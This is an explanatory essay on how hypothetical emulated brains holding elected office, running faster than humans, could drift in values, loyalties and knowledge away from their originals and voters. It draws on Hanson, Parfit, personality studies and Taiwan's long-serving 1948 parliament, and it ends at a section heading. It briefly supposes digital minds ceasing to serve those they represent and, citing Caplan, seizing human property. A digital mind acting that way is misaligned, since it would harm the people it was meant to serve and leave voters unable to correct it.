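# How emulated representatives could drift away from their originals and their voters

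## What an emulated representative is and the ways it can change

An emulated representative is hypothetical software that holds public office on behalf of voters and reproduces one particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The idea is part of the literature on whole brain emulation, the project of rebuilding a working brain inside a computer. Ordinary politicians can also drift from their voters, but an emulated one could drift much further because it could run much faster than its voters live. It might experience decades or centuries between elections, and by the end it may no longer want what its voters thought they were voting for, or remember much about how they live.

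### Emulation, copies and saved states

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a *simulation* if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an *emulation* only if it produces those outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The difference matters for representatives because they often vote on questions they never wrote about before taking office.

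No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues place work on humans at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) measures about one cubic millimetre. Researchers have published the fruit fly's complete wiring diagram, but in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) responded to some viral demonstrations by reminding readers that "we have not uploaded flies".

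The *original* is the human whose brain the software copies. To map a brain's wiring in enough detail, researchers currently have to fix the tissue chemically, slice it and image the slices, which they can only do after death. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about what a society of emulated workers might look like, the economist Robin Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain. So an emulated representative may well have no living original to compare it with, at least in the early years of the technology.

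Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate dispute. Carl Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an emulation functionally similar enough to a human could do almost any human cognitive task, whether or not it has mental states. That would include voting on bills. "Experience" here can mean whatever the software processes and retains.

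Because an emulation is software, anyone with the file and suitable hardware can copy it. In Hanson's account, the copy begins with exactly the memories and mental habits of the emulation it came from, and the two diverge as they have different experiences. An operator can also store a copy without running it. This *saved state* preserves the emulation as it was at one moment, and someone can later start it again from that point. Shulman notes that a saved state fixes a particular set of motives and loyalties, which every copy started from it shares at first. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own time.

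Voters who suspect that an emulated official has changed could, in principle, start up the version saved on election day and ask it what it thinks, which they could never do with a human politician. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a similar safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later modifications after seeing their effects. The paper mainly addresses deliberate modification, such as someone directly reprogramming a mind's goals, which is a security problem. An official that nobody has tampered with, but that has lived a long time, is a harder case for representation.

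### Speed-up and the length of a term

An emulation's *speed-up* is how many times faster than a human it runs. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, to be proportional to the speed of computation, so subjective time equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up.

| Speed-up | One calendar day lasts | A four-year term lasts | A 30-year career takes |
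| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 day | 4 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 10 days | 40 years | 3 years |
| 100 | just over 3 months | 400 years | about 110 days |
| 1,000 | about 2.7 years | 4,000 years | 11 days |

Even the speed-ups in the top rows strain the idea of a term of office. At a speed-up of 10, an official lives through a full working life between elections. At 1,000, it could go from the start of its career to retirement in most of a two-week recess.

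None of these speeds is available now, and the larger ones are projections about hardware that does not exist. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the closest thing to a whole-brain run at human scale is a 2024 Fudan University simulation of all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so its five minutes or so of biological time would have taken some ten hours to compute, and the researchers had to guess at most of the wiring from a brain scan. Hanson treats 1,000 times human speed as typical in his scenario, and he expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. Katja Grace explains why in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015): an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since it still has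 only one brain's contents to store.

Hanson expects managers to run fast because a fast manager can coordinate more tasks, and something similar would apply to a minister or committee chair. A fast legislator could also read every clause of every bill. On Grace's reasoning, the computing power needed to run one copy at 100 times human speed could instead run roughly a hundred copies at human speed, though they would need a hundred times the memory. Each of those copies would live through only four years in a four-year term. They would be better suited to work that can be split up, such as reading submissions, than to a long negotiation in which each step depends on the one before.

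An official could also change speed during the day, and would have to in order to talk to anyone outside, because at a speed-up of 1,000 a half-hour call with a voter takes about three weeks of subjective time. The subjective length of the term depends on the average speed-up, so short bursts of speed can make it very long. If an official runs at human speed for 23 hours a day and at 1,000 for the remaining hour, its average speed-up is about 43, and its four-year term lasts about 170 subjective years.

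### Values, loyalties and knowledge

Suppose a nurse from a fishing district has her brain copied, and the district elects the emulation to parliament. If the emulation runs 100 times faster than a human brain, it lives through 400 subjective years in four calendar years. In that time it could drift away from the nurse, or from the district, in several ways.

The emulation's values could change. The nurse cared more about jobs in the harbour than about protecting the seabed. After 150 subjective years in office, the emulation puts the seabed first because it weighs the same facts about fish differently.

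Long shared experience could change an emulated representative's loyalties, meaning whom it feels bound to, even if its values stay the same. For example, an emulation might still think harbour jobs matter most but, after working beside the same party colleagues for two centuries, vote for a bill that would close the harbour because they need its vote.

The emulation's knowledge could also become outdated. It might want what the district wants and feel bound to nobody else, but still vote to cut a hospital subsidy because it remembers the ward as fully staffed and doesn't know that a third of the nurses have since left.

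Knowledge is unusual among these because a fast official would become both more and less informed. If the other members ran at the same speed, the chamber would produce a full year of speeches, deals and quarrels in each subjective year, while less than four days passed outside. Nearly everything new the official learned would come from inside the building. It would come to know the rules of procedure and its colleagues' habits better than any human parliamentarian ever has. Meanwhile, each calendar year would add a subjective century to the time since its last night shift or wait for a bus. Its facts about the district would be fairly easy to correct, because the district would have changed very little in that time, but it would gradually lose its sense of which facts matter to someone living on a nurse's pay.

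Speed could also bring an official closer to its constituents' opinions than any representative has been. An official at a speed-up of 100 that works eight hours of each subjective day has 800 working hours per calendar day. If it spent them all answering letters, at ten minutes each, it could reply to 4,800 constituents every day. Whether it would keep choosing to do so depends on its loyalties.

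These changes can look identical from outside, because in each of the nurse's cases the district sees little more than a vote against its interests. But they call for different responses. A good report on hospital staffing would fix the subsidy vote but do nothing about the harbour vote.

The district should welcome some changes. If the living nurse, given the same hearings and the same time to think, would also have come to support protecting the seabed, then the emulation has *learned* something. *Drift* is change that widens the distance between an official and the people it should resemble, but learning can also widen that distance, because the voters have not sat through the hearings. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the humans would have concluded under the same conditions. Nobody can test this at a speed-up of 100, because no human can attend 150 years of hearings.

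### Four distances

Distance from whom, though? There are at least four candidates:

- the original as copied, which is the nurse on the day of her scan;
- the original today, if she is alive;
- the voters on election day;
- the voters today.

A saved state preserves the nurse as she was when copied, so the official's distance from that version of her grows only if the official changes. The other distances can also grow because humans change. The living nurse may retire, fall ill or switch parties. Today's voters have lived through events since the election, and some of them have moved away while younger people have joined the roll. The election-day electorate stops changing once the polls close, but it may have changed a lot between the scan and the election. If the scan took place in 2060 and the election in 2068, the district had eight years to change while the saved state sat in storage.

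So an official who never changes can still become a poor representative. In an extreme case, an emulation running at one-thousandth of human speed would experience a four-year term as about a day and a half. It would leave office with almost the same mind it had at the start, while its original and its voters would have changed over those four years.

Reducing one distance can also increase another. Say the district elects the emulation to get a sea wall built, and two years later most residents oppose the wall. If the emulation still supports it, the emulation is close to the voters of election day but far from the voters of today. Which distance should count depends on how one understands a *mandate*, the authority that voters confer by electing someone. People who see it as a promise will compare the emulation with the voters of election day, while people who see it as a duty to follow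 opinion will compare it with today's voters. The next election measures only the distance from the people voting then, and only as far as they can see it.

### Random and directional drift

How fast these distances grow depends on whether the changes tend in one direction. In *random drift*, an official changes one way one year and another way the next, and two copies in the same job become different from each other. *Directional drift* changes every copy in similar circumstances the same way, as would happen if sitting in a legislature made everyone a little more attached to it.

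Random changes and steady pushes add up differently over time. Suppose the official's position on some question is measured on a 100-point scale, and each subjective year it moves by a random step with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of *s* points. If the steps are independent, their variances add, so after *t* years the variance is *t* × *s*² and the typical distance from the start is *s*√*t*. If there is also a steady push of *d* points a year, that push alone moves the official *d* × *t* points, because pushes in one direction don't cancel out.

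As an illustration only, let *s* be 1 point and *d* be 0.1 points. Nobody has measured either number for an emulation. Over a four-year term:

| Speed-up | Subjective years | Typical random drift | Directional drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 40 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 400 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 63 points | 400 points, which is off the scale |

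Over a human-length term, directional drift is almost invisible beside random drift. The two are equal after 100 subjective years, at 10 points each, and after that directional drift dominates. Raising the speed-up from 1 to 100 multiplies random drift by 10 and directional drift by 100 over the same calendar time. A bias too weak to notice in human legislators could therefore determine the eventual views of an official running at high speed.

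The simple model must break down somewhere, possibly much earlier than the last row, where the official moves an impossible 400 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose the official's character pulls it back each year by 5% of its distance from where it started. With the same numbers, random drift levels off at a typical distance of about 3 points, and the steady push can carry the official only 2 points, however long the term lasts. The model could also understate drift. If the random steps come in runs, so that the official moves one way for ten years at a time under the influence of one party leader, the typical distance is about three times the figure in the table. The size of the problem therefore depends largely on whether a mind has a strong pull back towards its earlier self, which we can't determine from this arithmetic.

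Running many copies helps with random drift more than with directional drift. Shulman mentions the worry that copies of one emulation would change their values as their experiences diverged. If the changes are random, an observer who runs a hundred copies from one saved state can watch them spread out and average their positions. In the illustration, after 400 subjective years a single copy is typically 20 points from the start, and the average of a hundred is typically 2 points away. If the changes are directional, all hundred copies move 40 points together and agree with one another throughout. Their agreement would look reassuring, and only a comparison with something outside the group, such as the saved state or the voters, would reveal the movement.

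### How much of the earlier person remains

These figures track one opinion at a time. Derek Parfit's work offers a broader measure for the person as a whole. Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal identity* that a person's identity through time is by nature a matter of degree, even though people talk as if someone either is or is not the same person. He later defined *psychological connectedness*, in a passage Shulman quotes, as "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". Examples in the University of Kentucky lecture notes *PHI 350 Parfit* include remembering something the earlier person did and carrying out the earlier person's intention. The more of these connections survive, the more of the earlier person remains.

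Parfit contrasts this with *psychological continuity*, which needs only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Each year of a life can connect strongly to the year before even if the last year has no direct link to the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official loses 2% of its remaining direct links to its election-day self in each subjective year. It would keep 92% of them after four years, 45% after 40 and about 0.03% after 400, and continuity would hold throughout. Real forgetting probably does not run at a steady rate, and some links, such as a basic temperament, may hardly fade at all.

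Philosophers disagree about what a result like that would mean. On the standard psychological theory, a later person can be you without any remaining connectedness. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) reports that David Lewis disagreed, and accepted that a human body which outlived its connectedness would come to embody a different person. On Lewis's view, before its term ended, a fast enough official could gradually become a different person from the one the voters elected. On the standard view, the same person would hold the seat to the end, but the district could still be harmed by how that person had changed.

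The question would also matter to the official. Parfit (1971), in *On "The importance of self-identity"*, suggested that it may be defensible for people not to identify with themselves at some other time if the connections between the two times are weak. An emulation running at 100 times human speed, asked in the final year of its term about a campaign promise, would be looking back almost 400 subjective years. It might reasonably feel that someone else had made the promise, while voters would remember hearing it four years ago.

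## Robin Hanson's emulated workers and what is known about minds over long lives

Nobody has observed a mind over centuries, so we can only guess or extrapolate how strongly it would tend to return to its earlier self. Hanson made a detailed guess in *The Age of Em*, which he expanded in 2018. The closest data come from psychological studies that followed the same people for 50 or 60 years.

### Careers, leaders and older copies

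Hanson assumes a fiercely competitive economy in which employers copy whichever emulations do a job best. Copying an experienced worker costs no more than copying a beginner, so he expects most working emulations to be near the age of peak productivity, a subjective 50 or more. Their minds then slowly lose flexibility, and "within a subjective few centuries" they can no longer compete with younger emulations and must retire. He gave a shorter figure in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that the typical emulation, running at 1,000 times human speed, would live through about a subjective century in the month or so that the economy takes to double, and would need to retire at roughly that point.

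An emulated official running 100 times faster than a human would do a century of work in one calendar year and three centuries of work in three years. Even on the longer estimate of its working life, it would be due to retire a year before the next election.

Hanson's workers, though, retire for commercial reasons, when a younger one does the job better for the price. Voters might apply a different test, since an official too set in its ways to master a new budgeting system could still want exactly what its district wants. A mind that has stopped adapting may also have stopped drifting. The rigidity would do most damage at work, where colleagues, rules and alliances would change at the official's own pace, while the district would seem to change very slowly to an official running 100 times faster than a human.

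Hanson also expects leaders to run faster than the people they lead. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than among humans, partly because of this speed and partly because a ruler could give its most sensitive jobs to copies of itself. Emulations would tend to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, so a leader one step above its followers would live through 32 years while they lived through four. Leaders could drift away from their followers within a society of emulations, even if no ordinary humans were voting.

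Short-lived copies that Hanson calls *spurs* would do much of the work. An emulation makes them at the start of a working day and ends or retires them by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the main copy learns nothing from the tasks they do. This would shield an official from the influence of a lobbyist who spent the evening with a spur, but the official would also learn nothing from a spur's evening with an angry constituent, apart from any notes the spur left.

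Hanson points out that emulations could get a good picture of their own futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. Voters could use older copies to judge candidates in the same way. Suppose three copies of the nurse have already served in other districts, and by a subjective age of 250 all three were voting with their party leaders on nearly everything. Voters in a fourth district would then have evidence of how their own candidate might change, of a kind no electorate has had about a human. But the first copy to reach 300 would have no older copy to be compared with. The comparison is also weaker if the jobs differ, and Hanson thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, which would limit how much the experience of other copies could help.

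Archived copies would give a similar view of the past, and Hanson expects them to make some legal questions easier by clarifying what someone knew or intended. If an emulated official denies knowing that a friend's firm would profit from a contract, an investigator could start up the copy archived on the afternoon the official signed it and ask. That copy would have the official's memories from that time, and probably the same reasons to hide them. Even an honest answer would show only what the official believed that afternoon. If the official has since changed its mind about the contract, the copy would be little help in deciding whether the change was drift or learning.

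### Why a mind without an ageing body might still go stiff

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that software ages because any system tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt again as it adapts to its circumstances. He sees this pattern in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and single cells.

The mechanism depends on a distinction between *content*, the parts of a system that someone can add to or change without disturbing the rest, and *architecture*, which is everything else. Architecture becomes harder to change as the system accumulates content fitted to it. In a mind, a new colleague's name would be content, while a settled sense of what counts as a good argument would be closer to architecture. After two centuries of parliamentary work, an official would have a great deal of content fitted to habits it formed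 early on.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had already disputed the software part of this claim in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). He thinks old programs fail because people stop maintaining them. One of his examples is Apache, a widely used web server whose name is a pun on "a patched server". Another is Linux, which began as a way to run Unix on 386 PCs and now underlies Android. Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Hanson replied that such systems last because their core architecture happened to suit a stable problem. He says that when the problem changes enough, people have to start again from scratch, and that this happens far too often to be explained by youthful impatience with old code.

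The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because Hanson can claim that any surviving program had an architecture suited to its problem. It also doesn't settle the important question of whether holding office is a stable enough problem for a system to last, or would change enough over 400 years to need a different architecture.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised the simpler objection that human minds decline because human bodies do. Neurons die and plaques build up. Muscle and liver cells also deteriorate, although their tasks never change, so the commenters saw no need for a special explanation for the brain. Another commenter answered that scientists tend to hold on to outdated theories until they die, an observation that goes back to Max Planck. This commenter said that intelligence falls by only about five IQ points a decade, which seems too little to explain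 such stubbornness. Someone replied that top scientists are only 10 or 15 points ahead of ordinary researchers, so three or four decades of decline could erase that lead. Their expertise is also all in the old theory, which gives them a strong incentive to defend it.

Later evidence contradicts a claim from the same discussion, that artificial neural networks don't rot when their tasks change, because training can adjust them smoothly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that standard methods gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. These networks have no tissue to age, so prolonged adaptation alone can make a learning system rigid. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units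 to random values during training. The loss of plasticity supports Hanson's mechanism, but these networks are far simpler than brains, and people go on learning for many decades, so it doesn't show when an emulation would be affected.

A cure of that kind might work on emulations. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Critical take on The Age of Em* argued that engineers with access to every cell could protect an emulation's most important memories and attitudes and flush out accumulated clutter. Karl Hallowell, commenting on Overcoming Bias, made the related point that a designer who expects redesigns can plan for them. Hanson doubts that engineers will understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. In 2025 he was still arguing, on the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, that large codebases inevitably rot. If the emulation were an elected official,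 whoever decided which attitudes to protect would be choosing part of the official's politics.

### Copies that diverge and chambers that drift together

Hanson's earlier exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), was mainly about inequality in a world of emulations, which they called "uploads". Hughes asked whether a "clan", meaning all the copies made from one person, is a single very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately because he expected them to diverge quickly. Hughes agreed, except where copies were so tightly networked that separate selves never formed. He also wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies.

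Neither man estimated a rate of divergence, and Hanson added that nobody should feel very confident about such opinions. In *The Age of Em* he left open whether a copy's identity fades gradually as it changes or breaks at some point. He expected emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and clans to act together in finance and politics. An emulated official could therefore also be loyal to a clan. If 10,000 copies of the nurse work in private hospitals, the one in parliament may find it hard to be neutral about hospital subsidies.

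Officials who sit together in one chamber might not diverge much from one another, but the chamber as a whole could still drift a long way. In the Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson discusses drift on a larger scale, in norms and markers of status, which individuals find hard to vary because their associates share them. Songs and gadgets can improve through competition inside a culture, but he argues that shared norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the ones with harmful norms lose. A culture's norms can drift away from what works if they change quickly, the culture has few rivals, and it suffers no penalty for changing badly.

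Hanson thinks digital minds would face much stronger selection than we do, because competition would push their wages down to subsistence and leave them exposed to poverty and war. He is unsure whether they would have more cultural variety or less. He sees no reason their natural rate of internal drift would be very different from ours, except that everything would happen faster.

On this account, a legislature seems more prone to drift than the economy around it. It has one set of norms and no competing chamber, and it doesn't go out of business when its habits turn strange. Elections provide some selection, but for emulations running 100 times faster than humans, a four-year term lasts 400 subjective years. By the next election, nobody in the chamber may clearly remember how it used to work.

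Having many members reduces drift much less when the same influences move them all. In the earlier illustration, averaging 100 copies cut the typical random drift over 400 subjective years from 20 points to 2, but only because their steps were independent. If a quarter of the variance in each step came from influences on the whole chamber, such as a scandal or a dominant party leader, the average of 100 members would typically drift about 10 points, and adding members would barely reduce that. A second chamber started from the same saved states would probably drift about as far, but it could go the other way. Colleagues also adjust to one another, so each chamber could look settled to its members while it was drifting.

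Hanson thinks we should accept digital minds changing their values about as much as humans would have, even if the changes come sooner. That may be a fair standard for a civilisation, but a representative has the narrower job of acting for people who still live at a human pace.

### What long studies of people have found

Psychologists measure personality change in two ways, which correspond roughly to random and directional drift. *Rank-order stability* is the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two different ages. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. It doesn't reflect changes that everyone shares. If a whole sample becomes calmer by the same amount, for example, the ranking stays the same. Researchers measure shared change separately, as *mean-level change*.

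Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, combined 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. With the time between tests standardized to just under seven years, the correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn, Schwaba, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Personality stability and change*, analyzed stability in about 178,000 people and average change in about 242,000. They found that stability levels off earlier, in young adulthood. The most notable average change was an increase in emotional stability.

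These studies suggest that an emulation copied from a 50-year-old would start out fairly steady. But the correlations fall over gaps longer than seven years, and an official's term might last 40 or 400 subjective years.

*Sixteen going on sixty-six* (Damian, Spengler, Sutu and colleagues, 2019) compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans filled in at high school and again 50 years later. The average rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's relative standings at the two ages, was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The average trait shifted by half a standard deviation, in a pattern the researchers interpreted as growing maturity. If the spread of scores is the same at both ages, a correlation of 0.31 means that individuals' changes typically differed from the average change by about 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the average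 shift.

That fits the simple model in which random drift dominates at first and directional drift dominates later. But we shouldn't use it to predict when directional drift would take over, because much of the shared change happens as teenagers become adults, and nobody knows whether any of it would continue in a mind that had already been an adult for a century.

The longest follow-up found even less continuity. In 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 fourteen-year-olds on six characteristics, including self-confidence, perseverance and conscientiousness. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett, Johnson and colleagues persuaded 174 of them to rate themselves and nominate someone close to rate them too. None of the six ratings correlated significantly across the 63 years. A more complex model that allowed for differences between raters did find significant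 stability in steadiness of mood, and nearly significant stability in conscientiousness. Personality probably changed less than the near-zero correlations suggest, because teachers rating pupils and 77-year-olds rating themselves judge very differently, and a sample of 174 can easily miss a modest correlation.

Political attitudes seem to be steadier. *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?* (Peterson, Smith and Hibbing, 2020) used a panel of Americans first interviewed as high-school seniors in 1965 and last interviewed in 1997. Most people's attitudes changed little over those 32 years, but among those whose attitudes did change, liberals were more likely to become conservatives than conservatives were to become liberals. A high speed-up would magnify this kind of slight lean in one direction most.

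Some evidence also suggests that people tend to return to their earlier views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked at Americans who answered the same survey questions three times over four years. On most questions, people who changed their answer tended to drift back towards their old one, as if they had a settled position, and lasting change was less common. But four years is a short test, and living among the same families and neighbours may have helped bring people back to their earlier views. An official that spent centuries inside a chamber would live among its colleagues instead.

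### Ageing and experience

Age and experience increase together in humans, so researchers who follow people for 50 years can't easily tell how much of the change in their minds comes from experience and how much from ageing tissue. Emulation would separate the two, because engineers could reproduce how connections between nerve cells change with learning and leave out the processes that kill the cells. The emulation would keep whatever damage the brain had when it was scanned but wouldn't accumulate more.

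Studies of human aging hint at which mental abilities an emulation might keep. Psychologists distinguish *fluid intelligence*, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized intelligence*, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. According to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age*, fluid intelligence starts to weaken in people's 30s or 40s, while crystallized intelligence holds steady or grows into their 70s and 80s if they have no cognitive impairment. One possible explanation is that brain tissue wears out while experience accumulates, in which case an emulation would keep the gains and escape most of the losses. On Hanson's account, gaining experience itself causes some of the loss, so that part would continue in software. The human data are consistent with both explanations.

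Hanson's peak age has some support from a study by the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, which Healzer describes in *Fluid v. Crystalized Intelligence*. They combined test scores and personality traits from large existing datasets into a single index of functioning. PsyPost reported that one version of the index, weighted 55% to intelligence tests and 45% to core personality traits, peaked near age 60, and that 85-year-olds scored far below 18-year-olds. Scores fall steadily after 60, and if failing bodies cause that decline, an emulation could peak much later and have a longer useful working life than Hanson supposes.

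The causes of personality change are harder to separate. People may become calmer with age because their brains change, because of jobs, marriages and children, or because they know they have less time left. Hanson extends the human pattern to emulations and expects older ones to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious, to prefer peace to excitement, and to form stronger attachments. If those traits come from experience, voters should worry that an old official will grow more attached to its colleagues, since it spends its time with them. If they come from an ageing body, an official with a subjective age of 300 might be no calmer than when it was elected.

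### How far the evidence stretches

At a speed-up of 8, a four-year term lasts 32 subjective years, as long as the political panel. At 12.5 it lasts 50 years, as long as the American personality study, and at about 16 it lasts 63 years, as long as the Scottish one. Those studies began with teenagers, who change more than adults, so they may overstate how far a middle-aged official would move over the same spans. At a speed-up of 100, the term lasts 400 years, more than six times as long as the Scottish study and more than three times as long as the longest human life on record.

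Beyond that range, the answer depends on whether the correlation keeps falling, which a single measurement after 50 years can't show. If the 0.31 found after 50 years shrinks by the same proportion in every later half-century, it falls to 0.10 after 100 years and below 0.01 after 200. The official's personality would then be hardly any closer to its original's than a stranger's. If the correlation instead reflects a stable core of temperament, it could stay near 0.3 indefinitely.

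Averages can also hide rare events. In a 2016 criticism of Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan worried that emulations might seize human property. He pointed out that even a 0.5% chance per generation of emulations would mean a chance of around 40% per human year, because so many generations would pass in that time. Hanson replied that he had never offered much reassurance about what happens after the year or two his scenario covers.

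The same arithmetic applies to an official's loyalty. Suppose a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a drastic conversion, after which they no longer care about the people they used to serve. In a study of 1,795 people over 50 years, about nine would convert, too few to change the averages much. An official at human speed would have a 0.04% chance of converting during a four-year term. An official running 1,000 times faster would have about a one in three chance over the same term.

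## Taiwan's parliament of 1948 to 1991, which outlasted its electorate

Human legislators have already spent decades in office without facing the voters who chose them. In 1947 and 1948, voters across China elected the first parliament under the Republic of China's new constitution. The government lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and moved to Taiwan. Many members went with it and kept their seats until they died or, at the latest, until the end of 1991. They lived at the same speed as everyone else, so we can't learn from them how running fast affects a mind. But their parliament is a long, well-documented example of a mandate that the original voters could neither renew nor withdraw.

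### Elections across China and a move to Taiwan

The parliament had three bodies. The National Assembly elected the president and could amend the constitution, the Legislative Yuan passed ordinary laws, and the Control Yuan could impeach officials. Assembly delegates and Control Yuan members had six-year terms, and legislators had three-year terms.

Taiwan had 19 of the 2,177 county and city seats in the Assembly and 8 of the 759 seats in the Legislative Yuan, according to *Democratic elections*, an online compilation of Taiwanese results. Other delegates represented Tibet, Mongolia, occupational groups and women's organizations. Taiwan was one of dozens of provinces, but the parliament would soon govern little besides Taiwan.

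The Assembly first met in Nanjing in March 1948 and elected Chiang Kai-shek, leader of the Kuomintang (KMT, or Nationalist Party), as president. By August 1950, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time*, just over a third of the delegates were in Taiwan. The KMT insisted that it still ruled all of China, so a new national election would have to include voters living under Communist rule.

### How members stayed on after their terms ended

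The legislators' terms ran out first, on 7 May 1951. The president and the Legislative Yuan agreed three times to extend them by a year. Before the last extension expired, the cabinet asked the Council of Grand Justices, the judicial body that interpreted the constitution, whether members could stay in office.

In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 31* (1954), the justices ruled that members of the Legislative and Control Yuans would stay in office until voters had elected their successors and the successors had convened. They reasoned that a "severe calamity" had made elections impossible in practice, and that letting two of the government's five branches lapse would defeat the purpose of the constitution's five-branch system.

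The Assembly relied on the constitution's own wording. Article 28 calls for an election every six years, but its second paragraph ends each Assembly's term only when the next one meets. In a September 1953 telegram quoted by the Taipei Times, Chiang concluded that the first Assembly would remain until the situation allowed another election. In all three bodies, terms that should have ended on a set date now lasted until an event that depended on winning back the mainland.

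Many of the Assembly's powers also depended on the size of its membership. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of all delegates to attend, which meant 2,030 of 3,045, but only 1,643 had reported to the government by 1954. In February 1960, the Judicial Yuan's *司法院釋字第八十五號解釋* (1960), known in English as Interpretation 85, redefined the total as the lawfully elected delegates who could answer a summons to the seat of government. That cut the total to 1,576, according to *Abolished agencies*, a reference page on defunct Taiwanese institutions. The required attendance fell to 1,051. Four weeks later, the Assembly amended the emergency provisions so that Chiang could serve a third term.

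### Runners-up and supplementary elections

The Assembly and the Legislative Yuan handled vacancies differently. Under an October 1953 statute, the Presidential Office's *第一屆國民大會代表出缺遞補補充條例* (1953), an Assembly seat became vacant if its holder had been missing for three years and had not reported in person by a government deadline, or if there was proof that the holder had sided with the Communists and a warrant was out. The next runner-up from the original election then took the seat, unless the runner-up was missing too. Two runners-up challenged these rules in a petition reprinted in the Judicial Yuan's *司法院釋字第一一七號解釋* (1966). They argued that the government couldn't take away their standing because it came from the voters, but the justices upheld the rules as a response to the move to Taiwan.

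Runners-up filled vacancies in the Legislative Yuan only until 7 May 1951. The cabinet then stopped the practice because a runner-up serves out the rest of a term, and the term was over. The justices approved this in the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No.150* (1977). Sitting members could stay even though the same term had ended.

Runners-up kept up the numbers but gave the Assembly no new information about what voters wanted, because their claim to seats rested on the same 1947 ballots. New votes came only from Taiwan, where voters in December 1969 elected 15 Assembly delegates and 11 legislators, who received the same indefinite tenure as the original members. After further constitutional amendments in 1972, Taiwan's voters elected another 53 delegates and 36 legislators, this time to normal terms of six and three years respectively. *Parliamentary democracy in action* (1973), in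 the government magazine Taiwan Review, gave the reasons as (1) lowering the members' average age, which had passed 65, (2) replacing members lost to "the decimation of time", and (3) giving more seats to people born in Taiwan, who were 85% of its population.

The 53 delegates elected in 1972 joined an Assembly of 1,428, so they held less than 4% of its seats. By June 1990, the 84 seats filled in the last supplementary election, in 1986, were about 12% of an Assembly of 693. The share had roughly tripled, more because original members had died than because Taiwan had gained seats. The KMT also won 43 of the 53 seats, under rules that forbade candidates to criticize one another and while martial law banned new parties.

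### How many members there were

| Date | Assembly members | What the number counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1947 | 2,961 | Delegates elected, for 3,045 seats | Judicial Yuan |
| March 1948 | 2,841 | Delegates who registered for the first session | Judicial Yuan |
| Early 1954 | 1,643 | Delegates who had reported to the government, of whom 1,578 attended | Judicial Yuan |
| February 1960 | 1,576 | Official total after Interpretation 85 | *Abolished agencies* |
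| After December 1972 | 1,428 | Members, including the 53 new ones | Taiwan Review |
| Early 1984 | 1,036 | Delegates attending the seventh session | *Abolished agencies* |
| June 1990 | 693 | Members | *Abolished agencies* |

The Legislative Yuan shrank too, from 759 seats in 1948 to 461 members after the 1972 elections.

Some of these figures seem to conflict. The third of the Assembly that had reached Taiwan by August 1950 would be about 1,000 people, far fewer than the 1,643 of 1954. But the later figure also includes delegates living abroad, and probably some runners-up who had taken seats under the 1953 statute. *Abolished agencies* lists only 1,629 delegates attending the first session in 1948. That can't be the full attendance, because *How China Elects Its President* (1966), another article in the government magazine Taiwan Review, reports that 2,765 were present to elect Chiang.

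*Democratic elections* gives the total votes for president as 1,576 in 1960, 1,488 in 1966 and 1,374 in 1972. Those numbers nearly match the Assembly's membership in each year, so they probably include delegates who didn't vote. If so, the 94% listed for Chiang in 1966 understates his support among the delegates present, since he received 1,405 votes at a session that 1,446 delegates attended, or about 97%.

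### The dispute over the old members

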